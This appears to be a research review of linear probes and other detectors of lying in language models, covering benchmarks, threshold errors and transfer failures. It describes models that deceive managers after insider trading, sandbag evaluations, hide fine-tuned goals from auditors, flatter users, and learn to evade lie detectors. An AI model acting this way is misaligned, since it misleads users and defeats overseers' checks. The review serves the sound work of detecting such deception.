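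In the insider-trading test, Llama acts as a trading agent that receives an illegal tip. Its response counts as deceptive if it trades on the tip and conceals this from its manager. In the sandbagging test, Llama deliberately gives wrong answers in an evaluation of dangerous capabilities. The role-play test puts it in situations where its character has a reason to lie. The probe's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999 across these tests. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses at a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses.

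The researchers judged the probe's performance insufficient for a robust defence against deception. They found that a probe can activate on a scenario that involves deception even when the model's response is not deceptive. They also noted that the choice of threshold was highly unstable, and that small changes, such as reading a different layer, could change recall a great deal.

The insider-trading set contains only 80 honest and 91 deceptive dialogues. One per cent of 80 is less than one dialogue, so the set is too small to show whether the false positive rate stays near 1% in conversations about insider trading. The sandbagging set is larger, with 512 honest and 420 deceptive dialogues, but nearly all the deceptive answers are to questions about hazardous knowledge, and nearly all the honest ones are to general-knowledge questions. *A deception probe result changed* reports that knowing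 only which question set an item came from gives an AUROC of 0.946 on 912 of these dialogues. A probe that only recognised hazardous topics could therefore come close to the published range.

### The error in the threshold

In June 2026, Cooney and colleagues reported that they could reproduce the published recall only by copying a step in Apollo's released code that appears to differ from the described method. The described method averages the token scores within each Alpaca response, then sets the threshold so that 1% of these averages exceed it. The code instead pools the token scores from all the responses and sets the threshold at their 99th percentile. It then compares this threshold with response averages, which have a different distribution.

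With the threshold set as described, recall on the role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%. The threshold must have risen, so the original one flagged more than 1% of the Alpaca responses. This is surprising because averages usually vary less than single-token scores, so their 99th percentile should be lower. Cooney and colleagues don't explain why the threshold rose, but differences in length are one possible cause.

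Suppose that 980 of 1,000 chat responses have 200 tokens each, and that 2% of those tokens score 0.5 and the rest score 0. The other 20 responses have five tokens each, and their average scores are spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.9. These short responses contribute only 100 of about 196,000 tokens, so they barely affect the 99th percentile of the pooled token scores, which is 0.5. But all 20 have averages above 0.5, so using that value as the threshold for average scores flags 2% of the responses. A threshold that flags 1% would be about 0.7 and would miss a lie with an average score of 0.6.

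The correction changes only the threshold, so it doesn't affect the AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999. Cooney and colleagues give a corrected recall for the role-playing test but not for insider trading or sandbagging, so 73.2% may not be the probe's recall on those tests. There is no known public reply from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, and Cooney and colleagues don't mention the discrepancy in their LessWrong summary.

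### How a probe can rank well and flag nothing

Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe on instruction pairs and tested it on lies in which Llama-3.3-70B mostly denied knowing the answer to a hazardous question. The probe had an AUROC of 0.936 but flagged none of the 139 lies at the Alpaca threshold. At an earlier layer, the AUROC was higher, at 0.967, but the probe still flagged none.

This can happen in two ways. First, the threshold may be in the wrong place. If the lies score between 0.4 and 0.6 and the honest answers between 0.1 and 0.3, the AUROC is 1, but a threshold of 0.7 chosen using ordinary chat flags nothing. A threshold of 0.35 would separate the two groups perfectly.

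Alternatively, a few honest answers may score higher than every lie. Suppose that 5 of 100 honest answers score above every lie and the other 95 score below every lie. The AUROC is 0.95, but a threshold that flags at most one honest answer must be higher than every lie's score, so recall at 1% false positives is zero. Recalibrating the threshold cannot raise recall at that false positive rate, because the probe ranks the five honest answers above all the lies. Setting the threshold on each dataset's own honest answers raised the probe's average recall across the five datasets only from 28% to 32%, which suggests that a misplaced threshold was not the main problem.

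AUROC is a reasonable measure for comparing directions during development. It says much less about an alarm, which only ever uses the highest scores. Balanced accuracy, unlike AUROC, depends on the threshold. If the false positive rate is 1%, then

balanced accuracy = (recall + 0.99) / 2

so a balanced accuracy of 0.85 means a recall of 71%, and 0.52 means a recall of only 5%. On the models that Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned to lie, the instruction-pair probe and the Did-You-Lie probe had the same median AUROC, 0.75. Their median balanced accuracies were 0.52 and 0.65, so only one of them was close to useless at its threshold.

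Balanced accuracy can also hide which honest responses a detector flags. Another of Al Zami and colleagues' persona directions contrasts characters who deny what they know with honest ones, and scored 0.910 on the lies about hazardous questions. It flagged 88% of the lies, but also 95% of the replies in which the model truthfully said it didn't know. Those replies were only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers, so flagging them hardly lowered the score. A user would have learned almost nothing from the alarm about whether a particular "I don't know" was true.

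Recall at a fixed false positive rate is the metric closest to what monitoring requires, provided that researchers state which honest responses they used to measure that rate. For example, a recall of 73.2% at a 1% false positive rate on Alpaca doesn't show how often the same threshold flags honest role-play.

### When lies are rare

Test sets often contain similar numbers of lies and honest responses, but in ordinary use lies may be rare. Let π be the share of responses that are lies, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate. The share of alarms that are correct, called precision, is

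precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Suppose that one response in 1,000 is a lie. A million responses then contain 1,000 lies and 999,000 honest responses.

| Recall | False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73.2% | 1% | 732 | 9,990 | 6.8% |
| 96% | 1% | 960 | 9,990 | 8.8% |
| 100% | 1% | 1,000 | 9,990 | 9.1% |
| 73.2% | 3% | 732 | 29,970 | 2.4% |
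| 73.2% | 0.1% | 732 | 999 | 42.3% |

The disputed difference between 73.2% and 96% recall changes the number of missed lies from 268 to 40, but it hardly affects how much anyone should trust an alarm. Even a probe that caught every lie would raise about ten false alarms for each correct one. Lowering the false positive rate to 0.1% helps far more. Letting it rise to 3%, the lowest average rate that Al Zami and colleagues found outside ordinary chat, removes most of the remaining value.

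At this level of accuracy, a single alarm is not enough evidence to punish a model or block a response, but a probe could still serve as a first filter. The 10,722 flagged responses would include 732 lies, while the same number picked at random would include about 11. The filter is therefore worth having if a second check, such as a person or a slower monitor, can sort the alarms without too much time or expense. The share of alarms that are correct also depends on the assumed rate of lying. If one response in 100 were a lie, about 43% of the alarms would be correct at the same recall and a 1% false positive rate.

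If one response in 1,000 is a lie, a probe with 73.2% recall would need a false positive rate of about 0.07% for half its alarms to be correct. Checking a rate that low takes far more data than researchers normally use for calibration, because 2,000 honest responses would produce only one or two false alarms, and about 14,000 would be needed to produce ten.

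## Testing the probe on other kinds of lie

Someone who trains a probe on wrong answers about capital cities will probably want to use it elsewhere, such as on an agent's report on its own work. Researchers call its performance on these new cases "transfer". The new lies can differ from the training lies in topic, the model's motive and format. For example, one lie may be a single word and another a paragraph at the end of a long conversation. The new lies can also come from a different model, or from fine-tuning instead of a prompt.

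A probe can do well on a test that varies only one of these and do worse when the others change too. Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe on instruction pairs with Llama-3.3-70B and tested it on 1,730 lies and 498 honest answers that the same model gave under new system prompts. Its AUROC was 0.971 on that test but averaged 0.778 on five datasets from Liars' Bench, where the motive and format change as well. When a test varies everything at once, though, a low score doesn't show which change was responsible.

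### Where probes fail on Liars' Bench

Liars' Bench contains 72,863 lies and honest responses in seven datasets. Four open-weight models generated them: Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B, Mistral Small 3.1 24B and Gemma 3 27B. Two of the datasets, Gender Secret and Soft Trigger, come from models fine-tuned to lie. The Soft Trigger models answer falsely when a certain cue appears.

Kretschmar and colleagues, who built the benchmark, trained a probe on instruction pairs. They averaged its scores over each response and set the threshold on Alpaca. Its balanced accuracy was near chance on most of the datasets. The table gives AUROCs for Llama at layer 20, which the benchmark uses, and at layer 40, where Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe in the same way.

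| Dataset | The lie | Why the model lies | AUROC, layer 20 | AUROC, layer 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception | A false statement about the world | The prompt encourages it | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Convincing game | A false claim about itself, in a game | The prompt encourages it | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Insider trading | A false account of its own trade | The prompt encourages it | 0.93 | 0.34 |
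| Harm pressure, choice | A wrong answer to a hazardous question | Its own tendency | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Harm pressure, knowledge report | A denial that it knows a hazardous answer | Its own tendency | 0.12 | 0.94 |
| Gender Secret | A denial that it knows the user's gender | Fine-tuning | 0.45 | 0.52 |

At layer 20, the probe does well when the prompt encourages the lie and worse than chance when it doesn't. Motive seems to explain this difference, but the harm-pressure questions also have an unusual topic, and the benchmark doesn't separate the two effects. The doubtful answer keys that Cooney and colleagues found in the harm-pressure data may also partly explain the low score on the multiple-choice questions.

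When the probe reads layer 40 instead, its AUROC rises from 0.12 to 0.94 on denials of hazardous knowledge but falls from 0.93 to 0.34 on insider trading. A researcher who had only one of these datasets would pick a layer that fails on the other. The average over the first five rows rises from 0.68 to 0.78, which looks like a modest improvement and hides both changes.

On the other three models, the benchmark's probe averaged between 0.53 and 0.57. An equivalent probe at the middle layer averaged 0.77 on Mistral and 0.78 on Gemma, which suggests that much of the benchmark probe's weakness on those two models came from the choice of layer. On Qwen, the middle-layer probe averaged 0.50. The models' averages cover different datasets because the benchmark doesn't provide every dataset for every model. Qwen's include both of the difficult harm-pressure sets but neither insider trading nor the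 convincing game.

Kretschmar and colleagues also trained a probe on the benchmark's own data to estimate the best score a probe could reach. It was the only detector they tried that caught the false denials of hazardous knowledge. A language model that read the transcripts was the strongest detector overall, but it could not catch those denials because whether "I don't know" is a lie depends on what the model being tested knows.

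A probe trained on one kind of lie can do much worse on others. Al Zami and colleagues took the five Llama datasets that don't involve fine-tuning, plus a set of instruction pairs, and fitted a separate logistic regression to each. The probes averaged an AUROC of 0.983 on the kind of data they had trained on and 0.732 on the rest. Of the 30 combinations of a training set with a different test set, six were below 0.5. Training on five of the sets together and testing on the sixth raised the average to 0.850, still well below the 0.983 for familiar lies.

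Fine-tuned lie detectors can have the same problem as small classifiers. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on lies that open models had produced. On unfamiliar kinds of lie, the fine-tuned detectors barely beat models that had only been given a prompt, and larger prompted models often beat the fine-tuned detectors.

### Better on capable models, worse on trained lies

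Most of the evidence on Liars' Bench comes from models that are weak by 2026 standards. Probes like Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' had earlier done poorly on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which raised the worry that lies get harder to detect as models improve. A comparison with one model can't settle this, so Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters.

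Their test of prompted lies, Varied Deception, has about 5,000 trivia answers. Each question appears twice, once with a system prompt that encourages honesty and once with one that induces a lie. There are 64 prompts of each type. The prompts that induce lies include direct instructions, role-play and various kinds of pressure. Half of them also tell the model to stand by its lie when challenged, which makes the test harder for detectors that rely on a follow-up question.

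All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. The rank correlation between balanced accuracy and a published index of capability ranged from 0.41 to 0.71, on a scale where 1 means the more capable of any two models always has the higher score and 0 means there is no such tendency. Cooney and colleagues take this as some evidence that a model's representation of its own honesty becomes easier to read as the model improves. They did not ask any model to hide its intentions in its written reasoning, so the trend may not hold for the detector that reads that reasoning.

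The trend also covers only prompted lies. To test trained lies, Cooney and colleagues asked each of their 13 model organisms directly about the behaviour it was trained to hide, with control questions in the same format about behaviours it doesn't have. A Gender Secret model, for example, is asked whether it knows the user's gender and, as a control, whether it knows the user's age. The researchers trained new detectors on each organism, using the same kinds of training data as before, so each detector was tested only on activations from the model it was fitted to. The table compares median scores on the organisms with those on Varied Deception for the models they were built from.

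| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe, after Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier of answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The instruction-pair probe still ranks the trained lies fairly well and fails mainly because its threshold is misplaced. The unrelated-questions classifier has the same threshold problem and has lost most of its ability to rank them.

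The fourth detector, GPT-5.5 Pro, read both the reasoning and the answer and kept a median balanced accuracy of 0.82. The test included only lies whose reasoning showed the hidden belief, so we can't infer from this score how well GPT-5.5 Pro would detect lies when the reasoning doesn't show the belief.

### Was it the fine-tuning or the behaviour?

Going from trivia lies to a trained Gender Secret model changes both the kind of lie and its origin. The model now denies a belief about the user, and fine-tuning put that belief there. To separate the two changes, Cooney and colleagues used a control. They took the system prompt that had generated the Gender Secret model's training data and gave it to a model they had not fine-tuned. This model tells the same kind of lie, but because of the prompt rather than fine-tuning.

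The instruction-pair probe and the unrelated-questions classifier both had balanced accuracies near chance on the prompted version, so fine-tuning can't be the main reason they fail. They seem not to work on this kind of denial, whether it is prompted or trained. The Did-You-Lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 and AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.93 on the prompted version, so its lower score on the trained version may be due to fine-tuning.

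The control covers only two of the seven hidden behaviours, the male and female versions of Gender Secret. In the control, the system prompt states the secret, so the model's denial is a contextual falsehood, meaning that it contradicts earlier text. The trained model's prompt does not contain the secret, so the two conditions differ in both prompt and weights. The Did-You-Lie probe may therefore have lost accuracy because fine-tuning changed how the model represents lying, or because the probe works better when the transcript contains both the fact and the denial.

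Cooney and colleagues also doubt that their organisms cover every way a model could learn to lie. They made the organisms by fine-tuning on prompted answers, so some similarity to prompted lying probably remains. A model that learned to lie in ordinary training might represent its lies differently. All 13 organisms are also based on two closely related Qwen models.

### A contest on unseen lies

Researchers who design both a detector and its test can unintentionally make the test favour the detector. A contest with hidden test data reduces this risk. Cadenza Labs and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) ran such a contest, *Aletheia's Quest*, from the end of June through July 2026. They asked nine independent teams to create datasets of lies and honest statements, then ranked detectors by their average AUROC on datasets that the contestants had not seen.

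Teams could enter two tracks. In the black-box track, a detector could read the conversation and query both the suspect model and a smaller trusted model, Qwen 3.5 9B. In the white-box track, it could also use the suspect model's activations and output probabilities. While they worked, teams received scores on two validation datasets, Iris and Notus, for three model families. EleutherAI, which led both tracks for most of the month, published the organisers' baseline scores alongside its own.

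| Detector | Iris, Nemotron | Iris, Qwen | Iris, Gemma | Notus, average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: language model as judge | 0.970 | 0.964 | 0.949 | 0.556 |
| Baseline: mean probe | 0.475 | 0.950 | 0.812 | 0.543 |
| Baseline: follow-up probe | 0.479 | 0.989 | 0.753 | 0.523 |
| Baseline: Did-You-Lie probe | 0.491 | 0.854 | 0.338 | 0.569 |
| EleutherAI, black-box | 0.976 | 0.967 | 0.956 | 0.885 |
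| EleutherAI, white-box | 0.987 | 0.992 | 0.983 | 0.903 |

On Iris, the probes' performance depended heavily on the model. The follow-up probe was almost perfect on Qwen and slightly worse than guessing on Nemotron, and the Did-You-Lie probe ranked Gemma's honest answers above its lies. On Notus, all the baselines, including the judge, did little better than guessing.

EleutherAI made large gains on Notus without reading any activations. Its method hides the suspect's reply and has the trusted model answer the question. The trusted model then rewrites the suspect's reply as a plain list of claims and classifies the reply as honest or deceptive. This works when lies contradict common knowledge, and EleutherAI suspects that most of the contest's lies did. Access to internals raised its average AUROC over both datasets only from 0.926 to 0.945. That access included a linear probe, which the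 team used only when a transcript contained tool calls and the judge had found no claims to check.

The team was cautious about probes because several had done well on development data and then fallen to chance or below on the leaderboard. After the contest, it ran its five remaining linear probes on 28 collections of lies, with 6,168 examples in total. Each probe did very well on some collections but showed a statistically significant inversion on at least one. With 28 collections, a probe that scored at random would show an inversion at the usual 5% level about half the time, so one inversion per probe is weaker evidence than it sounds. The inversions on Liars' Bench are harder to attribute to chance, since the AUROC of 0.12 comes from 139 lies and 2,000 honest answers. EleutherAI now favours several narrow probes, such as one for factual errors and one for very short replies, with another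 system selecting the relevant ones.

On the last day, the SAIN team overtook EleutherAI on both validation leaderboards, with AUROCs of roughly 0.97 and 0.95. The organisers then ranked entries on ten held-out datasets. According to Al Zami and colleagues, the winner of the white-box track scored the suspect model's own judgement of its transcript instead of applying a passive probe to the activations.

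Al Zami and colleagues also ran their own detectors on eight of the ten held-out datasets and compared them with the 30 published entries. An ordinary instruction-pair probe, read at the middle layer, averaged 0.784 and would have ranked fifth. Their more elaborate detector, which combines a persona direction with a direction for what the model knows, averaged 0.657 and would have ranked sixteenth. On one of the fine-tuned models, it had an AUROC of 0.189. Keeping the model's written reasoning in the input raised this detector's average to 0.758.

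Fifth place is much better than the validation table would suggest for a simple probe. One possible reason is that the datasets are different. Another is that some contestants' probes may have been run on a model that had not been trained to lie. The fine-tuned Qwen models in the contest consist of an ordinary model plus a small set of added weights, and it isn't known whether the official system applied those weights when contestants read the activations.

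### Lies that the transcript doesn't reveal

Hollinsworth and colleagues approached transfer by training probes on much broader data. *Telling FIBS* tests whether probes trained on contextual falsehoods also detect introspective ones. When agents had been told to pursue a hidden side task, the best of these probes flagged more of the harmful steps than did language models that read only the agents' actions.

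One test of introspective falsehoods uses political questions. Models developed in China often give false answers on subjects sensitive to the Chinese government, even when researchers haven't fine-tuned them to do so. Hollinsworth and colleagues collected six models' answers to 90 such questions and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how likely each answer was to contain a falsehood. All four probe designs had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest.

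These lies arose in ordinary development, which makes them more realistic than most. But the test keeps only answers that Claude rated above 90% or below 10%, and leaving out the unclear cases makes the two groups easier to separate. The ratings also measure only whether an answer is false, and the model might believe some of its false answers. A probe could also do well on this test by recognising the style of an official statement.

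In a second test, Hollinsworth and colleagues pushed models away from their own answers. They first asked each multiple-choice question ten times without pressure and kept the questions that a model always answered with the same letter. Then they added a hint, described as an answer key, that pointed to another letter. For each question, they paired an answer that followed the hint with one that didn't. The probe had to tell these apart after the question "Would you have given the same answer without the answer key?" The axial probe did this almost perfectly on Qwen models with 9 billion parameters or more.

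A model that follows an answer key may trust it, in which case the new letter isn't a lie. The follow-up question partly avoids this problem, because claiming that the key made no difference would be false either way. But that claim is a lie only if the model knows that the key influenced it, which may be why detection was weakest on the two models that use the fewest parameters per token.

The third test uses eight model organisms with hidden goals, all based on Qwen 3.6 27B. Seven are from the set that Cooney and colleagues built, and Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the eighth. They asked each organism whether it had a particular goal, sometimes naming its actual goal and sometimes one it didn't have. They then deleted the reasoning, added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and applied an axial probe trained separately for each organism.

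| Organism | AUROC of the axial probe |
|---|---|
| Five of the eight | 0.904 to 0.997 |
| Gender Secret, male | 0.83 |
| Gender Secret, female | 0.81 |
| Maths sandbagger | 0.63 |

The probe may not have really failed on the maths sandbagger, which underperforms on English maths questions and denies it. Hollinsworth and colleagues cross-checked the result with activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. They concluded that the sandbagger doesn't necessarily believe it has the hidden goal when someone asks about it. It does write about sandbagging when it faces a maths problem, so the belief might be active only during the task.

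Adding an example of the sandbagging to the conversation raised the AUROC to 0.93. The example may have made the model aware of its behaviour. But it also meant that the transcript contradicted the model's denial, and the probe was trained on falsehoods of that type. The improvement is therefore better evidence of how the probe handles contextual falsehoods than of how it handles introspective ones.

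### Why the same organisms gave different results

*Telling FIBS* presents its probes as highly effective in a setting where Cooney and colleagues had found probes ineffective. The two tests share some model organisms but differ in almost every other way.

| | Cooney and colleagues | Hollinsworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Fragments of facts under two instructions, or answers about which country a city is in | 152,980 varied transcripts |
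| Probe | One layer | Six layers, and all tokens of the last question and reply |
| Score | Average over the response, or the activation at the model's own "yes" or "no" | Difference between the scores for a supplied "Yes." and "No." |
| Main measure | Balanced accuracy at a threshold set on Alpaca | AUROC |
| Organisms | 13, on two models | 8, on one model |
| Responses kept | Lies whose reasoning shows the belief | Lies that a monitor of the reasoning flags, and honest denials that it doesn't flag |

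Some of the disagreement comes from using different measures. A balanced accuracy of 0.52 can't be compared directly with an AUROC of 0.99. The comparable figures are median AUROCs of 0.75 for the two earlier probes and 0.908 for the axial probe. That gap is still large, and the broader data and more elaborate probe are plausible explanations for it.

The self-report baseline, an untrained comparison of the organism's own probabilities for "Yes" and "No", had a median of 0.913, slightly above the axial probe's. This suggests that 150,000 transcripts and a small transformer were not necessary to perform this well.

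There are at least two other explanations. Asking the model whether its reply was truthful and comparing both possible answers may draw out information that the earlier probes missed. The Did-You-Lie probe also used a follow-up question, but it read the activation only at the answer the model gave. Alternatively, Hollinsworth and colleagues may have kept responses that are easier to classify. They removed honest denials that the reasoning monitor flagged as suspicious, and a probe might also have mistaken these for lies. Running the older probes and the self-report baseline on the same responses as the axial probe would help separate these explanations.

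The probe still has some use despite the baseline's success. When models followed a misleading answer key, the axial probe beat self-report on the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model and on the two smaller Nemotron models. On larger Qwen models, both methods were close to perfect. The organism results support the claim that false denials can be told apart from honest ones using a model's internal state, but they are much weaker evidence that training on FIBS is what makes this possible.

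### One model that lies only to some users

The organism that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained themselves has a goal that depends on the type of customer. If the system prompt says that the user is an enterprise customer, the model responds to questions about graphics processors by steering the user towards renting them from Bird Labs, a fictional cloud company. If the user is on the free tier, it behaves like the original model, and a penalty during training kept its output probabilities for these users close to the original's. The model denies to both groups that it has the goal.

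For enterprise customers, the probe almost perfectly separated the model's denials of its own goal from its denials of goals it didn't have (AUROC 0.997). A threshold that flagged 2% of the honest denials caught 94% of the lies. On the free tier, the AUROC was 0.75, and a threshold with the same false positive rate caught only 2% of the lies.

Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free-tier persona might be said to believe that it has no hidden goal. If so, the probe is right not to flag the denial. This reading also fits the stricter definition used by Cooney and colleagues, which counts a statement as a lie only if the model believes the opposite when it speaks. Under the Liars' Bench definition, the same denial could be a lie that the probe misses. That remains possible because free-tier denials of the Bird Labs goal still tended to score higher than denials of other goals (AUROC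 0.75).

Whichever definition is used, an auditor who questioned this model only as a free user would probably clear it, and the model would keep steering enterprise customers to Bird Labs. To catch it, the auditor would have to elicit the persona that has the goal, without knowing in advance that the customer's tier matters.

Training a model on a lie detector's output may also change the lies that developers need to detect. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, found that such training can make a model more honest or lead it to evade the detector. A probe's test scores from before the training may therefore no longer apply.

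## Explaining why probes fail to transfer

A probe could work on one kind of lie but fail on another for at least three reasons. The model may have no shared representation of dishonesty, so that denying a secret and flattering a user produce unrelated patterns in its activations. It may have a shared representation that the probe missed because it was trained on too narrow a set of examples. Or it may have several representations, some common to many kinds of lie and others to only a few. If nothing is shared, developers need a separate probe for every kind of lie and will miss any kind they did not anticipate. If the training set was too narrow, more varied examples should be enough.

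### Negation and a second dimension

Negation is the simplest case to explain. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes classified most plain statements correctly but most negated ones incorrectly. In *Truth Is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) found that truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace, or plane, within the space of activations. According to Ying and colleagues, this accounts for such failures.

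To see how a second dimension can cause the problem, suppose one coordinate is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. A second coordinate is 1.5 if the statement would be true with any "not" deleted, and −1.5 if it would be false. The two coordinates always have the same sign for statements without "not".

| Statement | True? | Activation | Score after training on plain statements | Score after training on all four |
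|---|---|---|---|---|
| The earth orbits the sun | yes | (1, 1.5) | 6.5 | 2 |
| The sun orbits the earth | no | (−1, −1.5) | −6.5 | −2 |
| The sun doesn't orbit the earth | yes | (1, −1.5) | −2.5 | 2 |
| The earth doesn't orbit the sun | no | (−1, 1.5) | 2.5 | −2 |

A difference of means fitted to only the plain statements gives the direction (2, 3), which ranks the negated statements backwards. Fitted to all four statements, it gives (2, 0), which ranks them all correctly. A general truth direction therefore existed, but fitting to only the plain statements missed it. Real activations are messier, and Levinstein and Herrmann's probes remained close to chance on negated statements even after training on some of them.

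### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues looked for the same pattern across a wider range of truths and lies. They built datasets of true and false statements of five types:

- **Definitional:** a triangle has three sides.
- **Empirical:** water boils at 100°C at sea level.
- **Logical:** if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C.
- **Fictional:** Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor.
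- **Ethical:** the user describes an action, and the assistant replies that it is wrong or not wrong.

The ethical set has 4,000 examples and the other four have about 1,200 each, half of them true. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote those four sets, and the researchers removed poor or ambiguous examples by hand.

They added two kinds of lie. For sycophantic lying, they asked a model science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a biography of an expert user who favoured a particular answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they labelled the new answer a lie. Llama-3.3-70B switched 8.5% of the time. They paired each lie with an honest example that had the same question and biography, but in which the user favoured the model's original answer.

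For what they call expectation-inverted lying, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person and then supplied true and false statements as its replies. They counted the true statements as lies because the user now expects falsehoods.

On Llama-3.3-70B, every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of data it was trained on. Probes trained on any of the five truth types also worked on the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on the two kinds of lie. Probes trained on lies also transferred poorly to the truth types, where the one trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28. Yet a single probe trained on all the datasets did about as well on each as the best individual probe.

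The failure on expectation-inverted lying depends partly on the labels. A true statement is not a knowing falsehood, whatever the user expected, so an AUROC near 0.55 doesn't mean that the probes missed real lies. A perfect detector of false statements would have an AUROC of 0 on this dataset, so the score near 0.55 suggests that the instruction to be dishonest disrupted whatever the probes were using to tell true statements from false ones.

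### What pooled training proves

The pooled probe's success shows that a single weighted sum of the activations can classify the examples in every dataset, but not that the different kinds of lie have anything in common.

Suppose factual lies raise one coordinate from 0 to 1, sycophantic lies raise a second, and denials of a secret raise a third. A probe that adds the three coordinates gives all three kinds of lie a score of 1 and every honest response a score of 0. It looks like a general lie detector, but it misses a fourth kind of lie that raises only a fourth coordinate, because that lie also scores 0. An activation with 8,192 coordinates has room for many unrelated features like these.

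A more demanding test is to train a probe on every kind of lie except one and test it on the one left out. When Al Zami and colleagues did this, the probes did better than those trained on a single other dataset, but not as well as on the kinds of lies they were trained on, so the datasets seem to share something. Ying and colleagues, by contrast, trained their pooled probe on other examples from every dataset in its test. They acknowledge that its direction may be a sum of narrower ones, which could also explain why their general direction worked poorly for steering.

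The expectation-inverted data make the pooled result more informative. If the instruction to be dishonest only added a constant to the activations, it would shift all the scores under that prompt equally and leave their order unchanged. But the pooled probe has to rank false statements higher in ordinary conversation and true statements higher under the dishonest prompt. The activations must therefore contain something that depends on the statement and the instruction together, such as whether the reply goes against what the user asked for.

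Ying and colleagues then looked for general and narrow directions separately. They fitted a probe to all the datasets, removed its direction from the activations, fitted another to what was left, and repeated the process. The first direction classified 85% to 100% of examples correctly, depending on the dataset. After removing the general directions, and others shared by only some of the datasets, they fitted probes to one dataset at a time. These probes still did well on their own dataset, which shows that each dataset also has information of its own. They were near chance on most other datasets, as expected, because the procedure had already removed what the datasets shared.

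Another experiment gives better evidence that the truth types overlap only in part. The researchers erased all the information a linear probe could use to separate true from false in one truth type, then trained new probes on the others. The new probes were still perfect on their own data, and they still transferred well to some datasets but failed completely on others. The erasure should have stopped transfer everywhere if all of it had depended on one shared direction, and there would have been no transfer to begin with if the truth types had shared nothing.

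### Why similar probes can look unrelated

To judge whether two probes have found the same thing, researchers often use the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Some had taken cosines near 0 as evidence that a model represents truth separately for each task. Ying and colleagues found cosines near 0 for most pairs of datasets, including pairs where the probes transferred almost perfectly. For example, a probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts.

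The trouble is that the cosine counts every coordinate equally, while real activations vary mostly along a small number of directions. The researchers estimate that their data have fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192. A probe can have large weights on coordinates that hardly vary, and those weights barely affect its scores. They therefore weight the comparison by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together:

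cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) × √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

Two probes with weights (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3) have an ordinary cosine of 1/10, or 0.1. If the first coordinate has a variance of 4, the other two have variances of 0.01, and all three vary independently, then the numerator of the weighted cosine is 4 and the denominator is 4.09, which gives 0.98. The two probes rank almost every example the same way because they give the same weight to the only coordinate that varies much.

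Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. In simulations with five kinds of artificial data, the weighted cosine always explained at least 95%, while the ordinary cosine explained as little as 1%.

The fit is close because the formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, where w_Aᵀ Σ w_B is their covariance. If a probe trained on the test dataset separates lies from honest responses well, another probe whose scores closely follow it must do nearly as well. Calculating the correlation requires a probe already trained on the test dataset, so it can't be used to predict how well a detector will do on a kind of lie for which nobody has labels. The formula does show that a low ordinary cosine is poor evidence of separate representations.

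### The dispute over sycophancy

Probes failed most clearly on sycophancy in these experiments, and the failure was worse in instruction-tuned models than in base models. Ying and colleagues conclude that tuning moves sycophancy away from other falsehoods in the model's activations. They suggest that this may help explain why tuned models flatter users more, but they did not test that link directly. In Qwen models, the difference between base and tuned versions appeared only with a heavier penalty on large probe weights. Even on base models, the probes scored too low to detect sycophancy reliably.

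*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) argues that sycophancy and other falsehoods involve many of the same attention heads, the parts of each layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. In twelve open-weight models, Pandey ranked heads by how much their output changes when a user's claim is wrong instead of right, and separately ranked them using true and false statements about other facts. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the top 15 heads were the same in both rankings, compared with about one expected by chance. Across the twelve models, the overlap ranged from 40% to 87%.

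Switching off the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its rate of agreement with wrong users from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy on true-or-false questions hardly changed (69% before, 70% after). This suggests that the heads make the model less likely to agree with a mistaken user. But in Qwen3-8B the same intervention lowered agreement by 61 percentage points, so the heads do not have the same effect in every model.

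Pandey also found much better probe transfer. Probes trained on sycophancy prompts had AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.85 on plain true and false statements in three models, but only 0.61 in the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Pandey suggests that earlier results were weaker because probes fitted to the full residual stream learn details of their particular task, while a difference of means captures only what the tasks share. Pandey attributes the limited overlap found by Genadi and colleagues to differences in prompt format instead.

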